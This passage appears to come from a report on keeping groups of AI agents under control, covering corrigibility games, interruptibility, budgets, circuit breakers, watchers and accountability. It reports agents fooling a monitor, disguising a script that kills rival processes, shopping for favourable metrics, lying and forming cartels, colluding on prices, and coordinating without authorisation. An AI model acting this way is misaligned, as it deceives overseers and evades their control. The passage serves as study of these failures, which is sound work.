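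If the values of the actions aren't additive, an agent that expects the other to act must consider what its own action would add, $z = f(u_1, u_2) - u_2$. It waits if $z$ passes the test for a single agent. Suppose two copies of one model each expect their own action to be worth 0.4, with $\sigma = \beta = 1$, so that the threshold is 0.5. Either copy would wait if it were alone. But if the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum, each copy's contribution rises to 0.55 once it expects the other to act, so it acts. Both acting is then an equilibrium, even though the copies have the same goal and the same beliefs.

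On the overloaded server, the agents' actions are worth less together than separately. If two actions together are worth 0.3 less than the sum of their separate values, an agent's contribution falls to 0.1 when the other acts, and the agent waits. If they are worth 1 less, the contribution is $-0.6$ and the agent switches itself off, which is a failure under the definition but relieves the server. As more agents join in, an agent that understands the group is overloading the server therefore becomes less inclined to act. The danger is greatest when agents believe that their actions help each other.

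#### Two advertising campaigns

Disagreement can also undo waiting. In the published paper's example, each of two agents controls an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, so the profit is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each agent thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's $-0.48$, with $\sigma = \beta = 1$. The table shows the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first:

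| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

The company has only one profit, so the two figures in each box differ only because the agents estimate it differently. Each would wait if the other had scrapped its campaign, since 0.49 is more than 0.48. But if both are waiting, agent 1 expects slightly more profit from launching, because the manager might otherwise mistakenly run only agent 2's campaign. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 prefers to launch too. The only equilibrium is for both to launch, although both agents expect more profit if both wait.

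An operator might prevent this by making the agents choose in turn, depending on who goes first. Suppose the second agent sees the first one's choice, and neither can change its decision. With the figures in the table, if agent 1 goes first, it waits, because agent 2 will then wait too. If agent 2 goes first, both agents launch.

Agrawal and colleagues mostly analyse two agents that choose once, at the same moment, without communicating. They report similar failures for many other ways of combining two values, but leave those results to a longer version of the paper. Agents on a real server act thousands of times, can see some of each other's choices and may be able to talk. Each of these differences could make waiting easier or harder to sustain.

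In the model, the human also sees the combined value of both actions, which is unusual. With twenty agents, she would have to compare $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. In practice, an engineer is more likely to see one request at a time. If each agent asks, "May I send 60 requests this hour?", she may reasonably say yes twenty times and overload the server, even though every agent is corrigible and waits for her answer. She needs to see the total for her approval to protect the server.

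#### How good the human has to be

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had studied a simpler case. Two robots with the same payoff have to process two resources but don't know which of them should take which. Each can choose for itself or let a human choose. The best division is worth 4 and the worst is worth 1. If the robots consider both possible divisions equally likely to be the right one, letting the human decide is an equilibrium when the human chooses correctly more than two thirds of the time. (This figure follows from the payoffs in the paper, which presents its own results as a diagram.)

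They also found that when robots weren't sure whether their interests conflicted, a robot in some cases became more willing to ask the human as the human became less reliable. Designers therefore can't assume that what holds for one agent also holds for two.

Another approach is to make obedience to a stop command independent of such calculations. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of value can express the rule "never disobey a shutdown command". The penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so the designer has to rank the command above every other objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) develops a version of this ranking for a single agent that acts repeatedly, and also considers whether any agents it creates will be corrigible.

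An agent that ranked asking permission above everything else would wait no matter what it expected the others to do, so it would have no reason to act in either table above. This is an inference from results about single agents. Ranking permission first also doesn't help the engineer who approves twenty harmless-looking requests.

### Interrupting agents while they learn

An agent that learns from experience might learn to avoid interruptions. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't change the policy it ends up learning. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) showed that this is harder in a group, because agents also learn from interruptions to others.

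In one example, two self-driving cars follow each other along a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is very close behind. Bob never takes over. Both cars get a reward for speed and a penalty for driving too close to the vehicle in front, so Bob's car learns to accept the small penalty and stay close. Adam's car still obeys him completely, but he is afraid to brake when the road is covered in snow.

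El Mhamdi and colleagues set two conditions for a group of agents to be safely interruptible. The agents must keep trying every action in every situation, and what an agent learns from a given action must not depend on how often people interrupt. They prove that agents can meet both conditions if each sees what all the others do, explores enough, and uses a suitable learning rule. One suitable rule is that of *Q-learning*, a common method in which an agent keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action.

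Interruptions can mislead agents that see only their own actions, even in a tiny game. Suppose A and B each pick 0 or 1, and both get a reward if they match. B has come to prefer 1 but picks at random on 20% of its turns, so A gets a reward 10% of the time when it picks 0. If people interrupt B on 90% of its turns and make it pick 1, A's choice of 0 gets a reward only 1% of the time. A can't tell that the interruptions are the reason, so it learns that 0 is a worse choice than it really is.

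The remedy is to tell every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, and have them all leave that step out of their learning. This works in theory for any number of agents, but a large group discards most of its steps. If people interrupt each agent independently on 5% of steps, twenty agents can learn from about 36% of the steps, and a hundred agents from about 0.6%. Interrupting all the agents on the same steps would discard far fewer.

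These proofs cover agents that store what they learn in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks as an open problem, and there appears to be no comparable proof for groups of language-model agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that trusted overseers, some of them automated, should be able to stop a single action or a whole run. It also calls for safe ways to resume work after an unnecessary stop. To stop a whole run, overseers would need a record of every process that an agent has started or handed to another agent. Keeping such a record can be difficult, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026 when it found another version of its model still running days after it thought it had shut them all down.

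### Limits that need nobody's judgement

A fixed limit stops agents even if they wouldn't have asked a person whether to continue. A *budget* ends a run when it has used a set amount of money, computing or other resources. A *time limit* ends it at a set time. A *checkpoint* halts it at regular intervals until a person lets it continue, and an *automatic pause* halts it when some measurement, such as the server's load, passes a threshold. All of these can end work towards a goal that the agents can never achieve, such as "as many reports as possible".

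Stops from outside the group also avoid the problem in the two payoff tables. If software halts the whole group every hour and shows an engineer the total number of requests, no agent has to decide whether to wait, and none can gain by going first. The engineer makes one decision about all 1,200 requests instead of twenty decisions about 60 each.

#### Loops that outlast every cap

Fixed limits work only if someone puts them in the right place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for *infinite agentic loops* in 6,549 public software projects that use language-model agents. They defined such a loop as a cycle in which a program can keep calling a model, a tool or another agent with no effective limit.

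Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads a program's source code without running it. It works in four steps:

1. It translates code written for eight different agent frameworks into one common form, which records the loops, model calls, tool calls and limits.
2. It draws a graph of how each part of the program can lead to another, including connections that the framework makes behind the scenes, such as one agent handing work to another.
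3. It looks for cycles in the graph that could repeat costly steps or keep adding to the agent's memory, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
4. A language model then removes likely false alarms.

The first three steps produced 340 candidates, and the language model reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers examined each one and confirmed 68 infinite loops in 47 projects.

| Kind of loop | Confirmed cases |
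|---|---|
| Retrying after an error | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents with no limit on turns | 14 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that restart the process | 7 |
| Delegation to other agents, or repeated evaluation | 5 |

One project, an assistant from Nvidia, keeps calling the model until it gets a usable answer. After each failure, it adds a message asking the model to "Respond with a real output," so each call costs more than the last. Nothing limits the number of calls. In 26 of the 68 cases, the decision to stop was left to the model in some way.

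A program can also have a limit that doesn't cover the whole cycle. Suppose a writing agent may take at most 10 turns per run, and a checking agent sends back any report that isn't good enough. Each rejection starts the writer again with 10 new turns. After 100 rejections, the writer may have taken 1,000 turns without exceeding its limit in any run. The program needs a limit on the number of rejections or on the two agents' combined turns. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set such limits by default and apply them to the whole cycle, including every agent in it.

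The confirmed loops affected 0.7% of the projects. The true share is probably higher, because the tool reads only programs written in Python with one of eight frameworks, and the researchers later found seven cases it had missed. These loops are places where a program could repeat forever, but the study doesn't show how often any program did. The last step is somewhat unreliable, since the language model kept 68 of the real cases in one run, 64 in another and 60 in a third.

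The server agents would pass this inspection, because no cycle connects them.

#### One budget for the whole group

If the company gives each of the twenty agents a budget of \$50, the group can spend \$1,000. But if every agent can start two others, each with its own \$50, one agent can become 2,047 agents after ten generations, with a combined budget of more than \$100,000. The company can prevent this by making every agent pay for its helpers out of its own budget. The group can then spend at most \$1,000, however many helpers the agents start.

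Alternatively, all the agents could draw on one account. This works better when some have much more to do than others, but it needs careful programming. Suppose the group has spent \$990 of its \$1,000, and all twenty agents check the balance at once. Each finds enough for a \$10 task and starts one, so the group spends \$1,190. To avoid this, the program that manages the account has to set the money aside before an agent starts its task, so that only the first agent gets the last \$10.

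Enforcing the limit at the resource is often simplest. A server, for example, could refuse every request after the thousandth in an hour, and nobody would need to know how many agents there are. But handling the refused requests would still take some work, and agents might keep retrying, as they did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

### Five seconds that helped stop a crash

Stock and futures exchanges have used automatic pauses, called *circuit breakers*, for decades. The best-known example is from 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes what happened.

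That afternoon, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about \$4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

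By then, the price had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

The pause didn't require anyone to understand the cause of the crash or any trader to volunteer to stop first. But a single event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. The comparison with AI agents is also imperfect, because the pause gave time for new buyers to arrive who wanted something different from the sellers. Twenty copies with one objective would probably resume exactly where they left off. If jobs pile up during a ten-minute pause, the server agents will come back with 200 requests waiting and may send them all at once. So a pause needs to change something, for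 example by giving an engineer time to investigate or by restarting the agents at a lower rate.

The pause also covered only one market. Individual shares kept trading, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those just before, some at a penny a share. Many trading firms had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far. Each pause made sense for the firm that used it, but together they left hardly anyone to trade with. When agents depend on each other, stopping them one at a time can do more damage than stopping them all together.

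#### Where to put the threshold

The American stock market also had a circuit breaker for all shares, but it did not trigger that day. Its lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9%.

A lower threshold causes more false alarms. Suppose the server's hourly requests are normally distributed, with a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of about 50. A pause at 1,000 would halt the group by chance about once every 44 hours. A pause at 1,100 would do so about once every three and a half years, but the group could then run almost 10% over the server's limit indefinitely without triggering it. If false alarms become a nuisance, someone will probably raise the threshold or switch off the pause.

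#### Hurrying to beat the limit

A visible threshold can also make people rush to act before it is reached. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Both halts occurred on the first day and again three days later. Investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell before the next halt. The Chinese regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect" when it withdrew the rule after four trading days.

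Those investors were competing to get out. If the fifty email agents share one objective and a limit of 10,000 emails, it makes no difference to any of them who sends the last one, so the limit gives them no reason to hurry. But if the operator scores each agent on its own emails, they will compete to send the remaining ones. A time limit can cause a rush even when the agents share an objective. A group told to write as many reports as possible by five o'clock achieves more by working faster, and may skip its checks. An operator worried about this can also limit the amount of work.

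#### Work that is half finished

Stopping can itself cause harm. Suppose a group of agents is moving customer records to a new database, and each agent deletes a batch from the old database before writing it to the new one. If a budget runs out between the two steps, those records are lost. A budget could also stop only one of two agents that have to stop together, like the pair that ran the pumps.

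Part of the solution is to design the work so that an agent can stop safely at any moment, for example by copying each batch and checking the copy before deleting the original. Where this isn't possible, the operator can stop the group in two stages. The agents first stop taking new jobs and have a minute to finish or undo their current ones. Then the software ends whatever is still running.

The fifty email agents could overshoot by another 100 emails in the extra minute, so the company would have to begin the stop that much earlier. If the agents are doing something like copying stolen data, the operator won't want to give them a minute to finish. The company therefore needs an orderly stop for ordinary limits and an immediate one for emergencies, and it has to decide before the run which events call for each.

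## Giving agents several objectives, or different ones

A budget or a pause can halt a group, but the agents still have the same goal when they start again. An operator could change the goals instead. "Diversifying the objectives" can mean giving every server agent the same mix of goals, such as completing jobs and keeping the server fast, or giving different agents different goals, so that some complete jobs and others protect the server. The company could also run the agents on different models, which is easy to confuse with both of these but leaves the agents with a single goal.

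| What varies | Example | Failure it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Goals within each agent | Every agent completes jobs and keeps pages loading quickly | The objective leaves out the limit |
| Goals between agents | Nineteen agents complete jobs and one protects the server | No agent has the task of stopping the others |
| Models, with the same goal | Models from four developers all complete jobs | All the agents make the same mistake at once |

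None of these tells an agent what the group's total is, or makes news of it arrive sooner.

### Why adding up the goals is not enough

Suppose a group of agents runs a factory that draws on a reservoir. The agents can produce 100 units of output and empty the reservoir, or produce 45 units and leave 45 units of water. If their objective is the sum of output and water, the first option scores 100 and the second 90, so they empty the reservoir. Adding the square roots reverses the choice:

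$$\sqrt{100}+\sqrt{0}=10, \qquad \sqrt{45}+\sqrt{45}\approx 13.4.$$

The square root is a *concave* function, meaning each extra unit adds less than the one before. The first unit of water adds 1 to the score and the hundredth adds only 0.05, so a goal the agents have neglected is always worth some attention.

If the objective remains a sum but gives water more weight, the agents still go to one extreme or the other. Suppose they can choose any mixture of output and water, and each unit of water they leave reduces output by about 1.22 units. They still empty the reservoir if a unit of water counts for 1.2 units of output, and they stop production altogether if it counts for 1.25. The square roots instead lead to about 55 units of output and 37 of water.

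*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty of balancing goals to the usual practice of writing them all into a single function. In its example, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are written as a sum of three terms, so a robot could make up for harming someone by obeying enough orders. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) starts from loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. A strict maximin rule ranks options only by their worst result, so it places 45 and 45 above 100 and 0. A soft version gives the worst result extra weight but still counts the others.

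The balance that concave functions produce may still break a limit. If the nearby town needs 40 units of water, leaving 37 is too little. The designer can add a term such as $\log(w - 40)$, where $w$ is the water left. This term falls without bound as $w$ approaches 40, so the agents keep the water well above the limit. In this example, they leave about 59 units and produce only 28.

*AETDICE* (2026) describes an experiment with a term of this kind. A simulated walker learned to move efficiently but saved so much energy that it frequently collapsed. The researchers added the logarithm of the amount by which its safety score exceeded a threshold, set at 80% of the highest achievable score. The walker then stayed upright and remained efficient.

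In a group, the function also has to apply to the group's totals. If one agent has produced 100 units, the next unit adds 0.05 to the square root of its output. If twenty agents have produced 5 units each and each counts only its own output, the next unit seems to add 0.21. Dividing the same work among more agents therefore gives each one a stronger incentive to continue, unless they all judge their actions by the group's output.

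### Targets that agents can satisfy

With square roots, more output is always slightly better, so the agents still have no reason to stop. A target gives them one, because going past it makes things worse. Biologists call this kind of regulation *homeostasis*, as when a body keeps its temperature within a narrow range. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) defines the objective as minus the distance from a set point. For a single quantity $h$ with the set point $h^*$, the payoff is

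$$-\,|h-h^*|^{q}, \qquad q \ge 1.$$

If $q$ is 2, the penalty is 100 for missing one target by 10 but only 50 for missing two targets by 5 each, so the agent has a reason to attend to both targets. If $q$ is 1, the penalty is the same in both cases.

An agent with a target of 100 reports scores lower if it writes a 101st. The same paper has a version that penalises deviations in only one direction, which suits the server, where 1,200 requests an hour are a problem but 800 are not.

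An agent with a fixed target may still not stop. If the target is exactly 100 reports, the agent can never be quite certain that it has met it, so it may keep counting them. The designer can reduce this by accepting a range instead of a single number and by penalizing effort. The agent may then start a helper without these limits to do the work, so the helper's work has to count towards the same target and penalty.

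Like limits, targets that are safe for each agent can still add up to too much for the group.

### Language models that lost track of a second target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can respect such targets over a long run. They gave two small models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four tasks, and each model did ten trials of 100 steps on each task. After every step, the model saw the new state, a separate score for each goal, and the whole history of the trial.

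In one task, each model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model could only add to the quantity, so it had to wait whenever the quantity was too high. Both models mostly succeeded.

They did much worse with two independent quantities. In one trial, GPT-4o mini managed both for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 above its target of 100. In another, it began making almost every addition 5 larger than the last. By the end, it was adding 325 at a time and had passed the target by nearly 11,000. It earned 325 points for the last addition and lost about 110,000 for being so far above the target.

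Another task had two goals with no upper limit but diminishing returns, and the model could divide ten units between them at each step. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, but from the eleventh step it put everything into the first goal, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. Under the scoring rules, its last step earned less than one point for the harvest and lost 460 for the imbalance. The models did better when the prompt included a sentence saying that balance was beneficial, but they still sometimes failed.

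In the remaining task, the models harvested a crop that grew back faster if they left more of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much. GPT-4o mini took too little, and in one trial it harvested in a fixed pattern of 2, 3 and 4 units, even after the crop had reached its maximum.

The models' early success suggests that they understood the tasks. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that once a model had started to pursue one goal without limit, it usually did not recover. They hypothesise that developers train models on a plain sum of several goals, which rewards going to extremes. This can't fully explain the results, because a model that had added up the scores it saw would have stopped. They also hypothesise that a model starts to copy the pattern of its own recent actions. This fits the steady increases of 5 and the repeated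 2, 3, 4, but the researchers did not test the explanations against each other.

The paper's tables show selected failures, and the researchers don't report how often each kind occurred. Newer models may also do better. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that agents will respect a limit for a whole day because the prompt mentions it and they respected it for the first hour. Even a rare failure matters in a group. If each of twenty agents independently had a 5% chance of pursuing one goal without limit during a run, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would do so.

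The study tested one agent at a time. In the earlier *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) designed tests in which several agents with bounded goals share resources, which is closer to the situation on the server.

### Different models with the same goal

The argument for using different models is that copies of one model tend to make the same choices. The 18 of 30 agents that gave their code branch the same name all chose "mvp-game-loop", which nobody had suggested. Anthropic also ran a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject matter, and in several runs more than one agent called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does, settled on the same strategy. They then all betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced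 everyone's reward. Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and don't all run on Claude.

Agents that run on different models are less likely to all miss the same breach, so their votes are more reliable. The amount of a shared resource determines whether using different models also reduces the load on it.

#### Seven agents and a hidden capacity

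*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource, such as charging points for electric cars, that only $C$ of them could use at once. The agents knew neither $C$ nor how many agents there were, and saw only how many had tried to use the resource in recent rounds. If no more than $C$ agents tried, each of them gained a point and each agent that held back lost one. If more than $C$ tried, the resource was overloaded, and those that held back gained the point instead.

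Each agent used a very small language model to predict the next number in the sequence of recent attempts. A separate program that knew $C$ turned the prediction into a probability $\ell$ that there would be room. The agent's disposition $p$, between 0 and 1, set how far it followed the prediction. It tried to use the resource with probability

$$p\,\ell + (1-p)(1-\ell).$$

If the model predicted an 80% chance that there would be room, an agent with $p = 1$ tried 80% of the time, and an agent with $p = 0$ did the opposite and tried 20% of the time.

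Johnson compared five kinds of group:

1. Agents that ignored the predictions and tried at random, with probability $C/7$.
2. Identical models that learned by adjusting $p$.
3. Different models that did not learn.
4. Different models that learned.
5. Different models that learned and also joined factions of agents with similar dispositions.

The results changed when the resource had room for about half the agents. With less room, the random agents overloaded it least, the identical learners overloaded it most, and the mixed groups came in between. With room for more than 60% of the agents, the mixed learners hardly ever overloaded it, whether or not they formed factions. The random agents did not improve with more room. By the binomial formula, they overload a capacity of 2 in 32% of rounds and a capacity of 5 in 36%.

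The number of agents that act together explains this. If all seven make the same choice, either none try to use the resource or all of them do, which is too many for any capacity in the experiment. Agents in factions usually split into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent on its own. When one bloc tried, the other tended to hold back, so three or four agents typically used the resource at once. This overloads a capacity of 2 but fits within a capacity of 4. At a capacity of 2, factions still reduced overload by about 12 percentage points compared with mixed learners without factions, because they kept larger groups from forming.

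Johnson concludes that diversity and learning increase overload when a resource is scarce, and recommends identical, cheap software for seven cars that share two charging points. But this conclusion depends on comparing the mixed groups with the random agents. Those agents decide independently, using odds set by a designer who knew the capacity. Copies of a language model that all pick the same branch name are probably more like the identical learners. The mixed groups caused less overload than the identical learners did, even when the resource was scarce.

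The random agents' success suggests a simple remedy for the server. If each of the twenty agents independently chose to work each hour with a probability of 70%, the group would overload the server in about 11% of hours instead of all of them. It would send an average of 840 requests an hour.

The experiment is also limited by its small language models, which have between 124 million and 410 million parameters, far fewer than the models that usually run agents, although Johnson reports that GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did even worse than small models in a companion test. A rule in the software created the factions, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would form them unprompted. Each agent also played for its own points. Agents that caused an overload lost a point, which taught them to hold back, but the server agents lose nothing when other customers' pages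 stop loading. Using different models would not correct a goal that leaves out those customers.

It didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face either. Some of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol instead of OpenAI's research model. (Both models came from one company, so this was a weak form of diversity.)

### Agents with incompatible goals

An operator could go further and give the agents different goals, so that some of them have a reason to resist the others. Anthropic tested an extreme case in the experiment where three copies of one model each had to translate the same program into a different language. The program ran on a machine all three could reach, and they had four hours.

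All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. In one run, an Opus 4.6 agent had to produce a version in Rust, while another agent's monitoring program was guarding a version in TypeScript. The first agent planned to make its version report that it was written in TypeScript so that the monitor would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent used a script that kept killing the other agents' processes, and disguised it as a tool for checking the system's health.

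Better models didn't always avoid force. Nearly every Mythos 5 run ended in a truce, but in some runs Mythos agents first locked the others out, then reversed the lockout. When runs with Opus 4.8 or either of the two Mythos models settled, they usually did so within two hours.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest to see which version of the program ran best. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and gave up the program, even though their users had asked for different languages.

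This experiment makes different goals look riskier than they need to be, because the program could end up in only one language. Goals such as "complete jobs" and "keep the load under 1,000" are compatible most of the time. They conflict only when completing more jobs would push the load over the limit, which is when the operator wants an agent to object.

The truces are useful for ending a fight between three translators, but they have a drawback for an operator who relies on opposing goals. An agent assigned to protect the server might reach a friendly agreement with the others to tolerate 1,100 requests an hour. The agents assigned to complete jobs would also have a reason to propose a way of measuring the load that favored them.

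### Watchers and critics

A *watcher* is an agent that checks the group's total and can pause the others. A *critic* examines what the workers produce and objects to it. Each has a different goal from the workers, but neither needs to compete with them for the same result.

If the company tells the watcher to keep the load as low as possible, it will do best by halting every agent permanently. A target of no more than 1,000 requests is better, but the watcher can still meet it by halting everyone. Adding a small penalty for each paused agent gives it a reason to pause only four of the twenty. The watcher then has to balance two goals itself, which makes it vulnerable to the failures in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's experiments. A simple program could do this job without a language model, though it couldn't judge a limit that depends on context.

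The operator can avoid a fight by giving the watcher powers that the workers lack. In the translation experiment, the agents had enough control over the machine to lock each other out, so any of them could win by acting first. On the server, the watcher should be able to pause the workers, and the workers should have no access to the watcher's account. The watcher should also read the load directly from the server, since workers that gain from completing jobs have a reason to underreport it.

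The most direct evidence for such a role comes from the teams that wrote a program to treat sepsis. Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety restored most of the missing checks and repairs. That coder had a broader task than the other coders, but was still on the team and wrote part of the program.

Anthropic's experiments provide less evidence. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws in the security search that used a separate arbiter, but the company did not run the group without an arbiter for comparison. In the game-building experiment, some groups had to form specific teams, including play testers, but their games were no better than the other groups' games. Calling agents testers evidently did not get the faults fixed, although the experiment doesn't show whether the testers missed them or the programmers ignored them.

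Anderson argues that a monitor should always run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. He worries that many agents could go wrong together, either because they pass a harmful idea to each other or because they all encounter something in a shared environment, such as a codebase or a popular website, that changes how they behave. A monitor that runs on the same model and reads the same material could go wrong at the same time as them. It is safer if the monitor sees only the load and not the agents' messages, but then it can't determine why the load is rising.

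### The trade-off between collusion and conflict

An operator can assign goals in a prompt, but agents also bring habits from their training. Anderson expects different kinds of training to produce different failures.

If developers reward agents only for a group's success, the agents may learn to drop their own task whenever the group asks. That would make large-scale collusion easier. Pressure to communicate briefly might also lead them to write messages people can't understand. If developers instead reward each agent for its own contribution, agents have a reason to hide what they did so that others can't take credit.

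Competition brings other problems. Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents and to run businesses. Afterwards, in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses run by AI agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. He also suspects that agents that learn to resist manipulation by other agents may become more attached to their current goal, and so less willing to let a human correct them.

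Agents with competing goals can also collude. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. They were competing for each sale, but they all benefited from high prices. A worker and a watcher could likewise share an interest if, for example, the operator rewarded both for a day without interruptions.

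Anderson doubts that developers can solve this by adding another language model to grade the agents' behaviour during training. As long as the bad behaviour earns a high reward, agents have an incentive to make it harder to detect, or to collude in hiding it from the grader. Developers would have to change what they reward.

Mythos 5 was the best of the tested models at ending the fight over the program, but in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, copies of it also coordinated across separate runs without authorisation. The two situations differ, so the same trait may not be responsible for both. Still, an operator who chooses a model because it rarely fights with other agents should also test whether it stays independent of them when its job is to object.

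## Making individual agents and people answerable

An operator can also make somebody answer for what the group does, without changing the agents' goals. People use "accountability" for three arrangements. *Tracing* means finding out which agent or person did what. *Credit assignment* means changing an agent's reward according to its part in the result, so that it or its successors behave differently. *Responsibility*, in the moral and legal sense, means that a person or company must explain the outcome, repair it or accept a penalty.

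An operator can have any of these without the others. A complete log would let the company trace each of the 1,200 requests an hour to one of its twenty server agents, but wouldn't show which agent was at fault. The company could lower all twenty agents' rewards without anyone there answering to the customers whose pages stopped loading. A court could fine the company even if nobody worked out which agent did what.

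### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed, and by whether ignorance or compulsion was a fair excuse. He rejected blaming only the person at the top, because that ignores subordinates who knew more, and blaming everybody equally, because that treats the official who objected like the one who pushed the policy through.

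Before the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's staff knew about the earlier message board, but the leaders who dealt with the crash did not. Under Thompson's approach, ignorance excuses the leaders only if nobody could reasonably have expected them to find out about it.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that judging individuals can leave some of the responsibility unassigned, because every member may have a good excuse for a wrong that the group committed. They would hold a group itself responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Their argument relies on the fact that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. Suppose three engineers will stop the server agents only if the server is overloaded and the agents are the cause:

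| | Is the server overloaded? | Are the agents the cause? | Stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer B | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the engineers vote only on the last question, the agents keep running, even though a majority accepts each of the two reasons for stopping them. A voted to stop, and B and C can each defend their vote. The fault is in the committee's procedure, and List and Pettit think that holding the committee responsible gives its members a reason to improve the procedure.

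The twenty server agents don't meet these conditions, because they have no procedure for judging as a group whether to continue. They also own nothing that a court could take. The company that started them can judge the options and control the outcome, so it is the obvious party to hold responsible, but it still has to decide what to change among its agents and staff.

### Twelve agents that each have an excuse

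Suppose a service can take 100 requests a minute and twelve agents send 10 each, for a total of 120. Lawyers often test whether a person caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened without that person's action. If any one of these agents had sent nothing, the total would still have been 110, which is over the limit, so by this test none of the twelve caused the breach.

Under the same test, one agent can also get all the blame. If one agent sends 20 requests and ten others send 10 each, the total is again 120. Without the large agent, the total would have been 100, which is within the limit. Without any one of the small agents, it would have been 110, which is still over. The large agent is therefore the only cause under this test, although it sent only a sixth of the requests. If the company splits it into two agents that send 10 each, no agent is to blame any more.

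The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in the 1980s. An action counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actions that was enough to bring about the harm. Any eleven of the twelve agents send 110 requests, which is enough for a breach. Each agent is necessary within its set of eleven, so all twelve are causes.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004) added a measure of how responsible each one is. If at least $k$ other actions would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent, its degree of responsibility is

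$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

One other agent has to drop out before any of the twelve could prevent the breach by dropping out too, so each has a degree of responsibility of one half. With twenty agents, nine others have to drop out first, and each agent's degree falls to one tenth. The overshoot has grown from 20 requests to 100, so each agent is less responsible for a breach five times as large. This may reasonably describe how little each agent could have done alone, but an operator who based penalties on it would penalise each agent least for the largest breaches.

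### Rewarding each agent for its own part

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who worked on groups of learning agents at NASA around 2000, proposed rewarding each agent for the difference it makes. Let $G(z)$ be the group's score when the agents act as described by $z$, and let $z_{-i}$ be the same situation with agent $i$ doing nothing. The agent's *difference reward* is

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

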